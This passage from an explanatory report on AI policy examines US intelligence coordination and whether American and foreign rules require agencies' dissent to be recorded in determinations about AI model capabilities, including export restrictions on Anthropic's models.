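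Relations have improved since Gabbard left in June 2026. Jay Clayton took over in August, and a US official said that he recognised the Council's value. One US intelligence official said the CIA had begun to co-write some of the Council's assessments again in recent months, according to a fuller version of the Reuters report quoted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*. This account rests on a single anonymous source, and other officials said in the same report that problems persisted.

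No public report links the rift to an estimate about AI. But a joint estimate of what Chinese laboratories can do would normally go through the Council, and the CIA runs most of the human sources who might know. If the CIA stayed out, the estimate would be based on less evidence. It could also look more unanimous than it should, because footnotes record disagreement, but readers wouldn't know the CIA was absent unless the Council listed who contributed.

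### Whether any rule requires dissent in AI determinations

No published American rule requires a determination about an AI model to record an agency's dissent. Executive Order 14409 requires the NSA Director to consult, but not to record disagreement. The public text of NSPM-11 doesn't add such a requirement, and the export control rules didn't oblige Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to record objections when he restricted Anthropic's models. The unpublished framework or the classified annex to NSPM-11 might contain such a rule, but nobody has said so. The published arrangements in Britain, the European Union, China and Japan don't include one either.

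Ordinary export licences have a formal process for disputes between agencies, set out in an order President Clinton signed in 1995. A department that objects to the Commerce Department's decision on a licence can take the dispute to an interagency committee, then to more senior officials, and finally to the president. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic didn't go through that process.

ODNI's rules on dissent apply to intelligence analysis about AI, including the NSA's. If NSA analysts estimated that a Chinese model could take over a company network and the CIA disagreed, readers of a joint estimate should see both views. But if the NSA Director determined that an American model could do the same, and the Director of CISA thought the test was flawed, the determination could go out without mentioning the CISA Director's objection.
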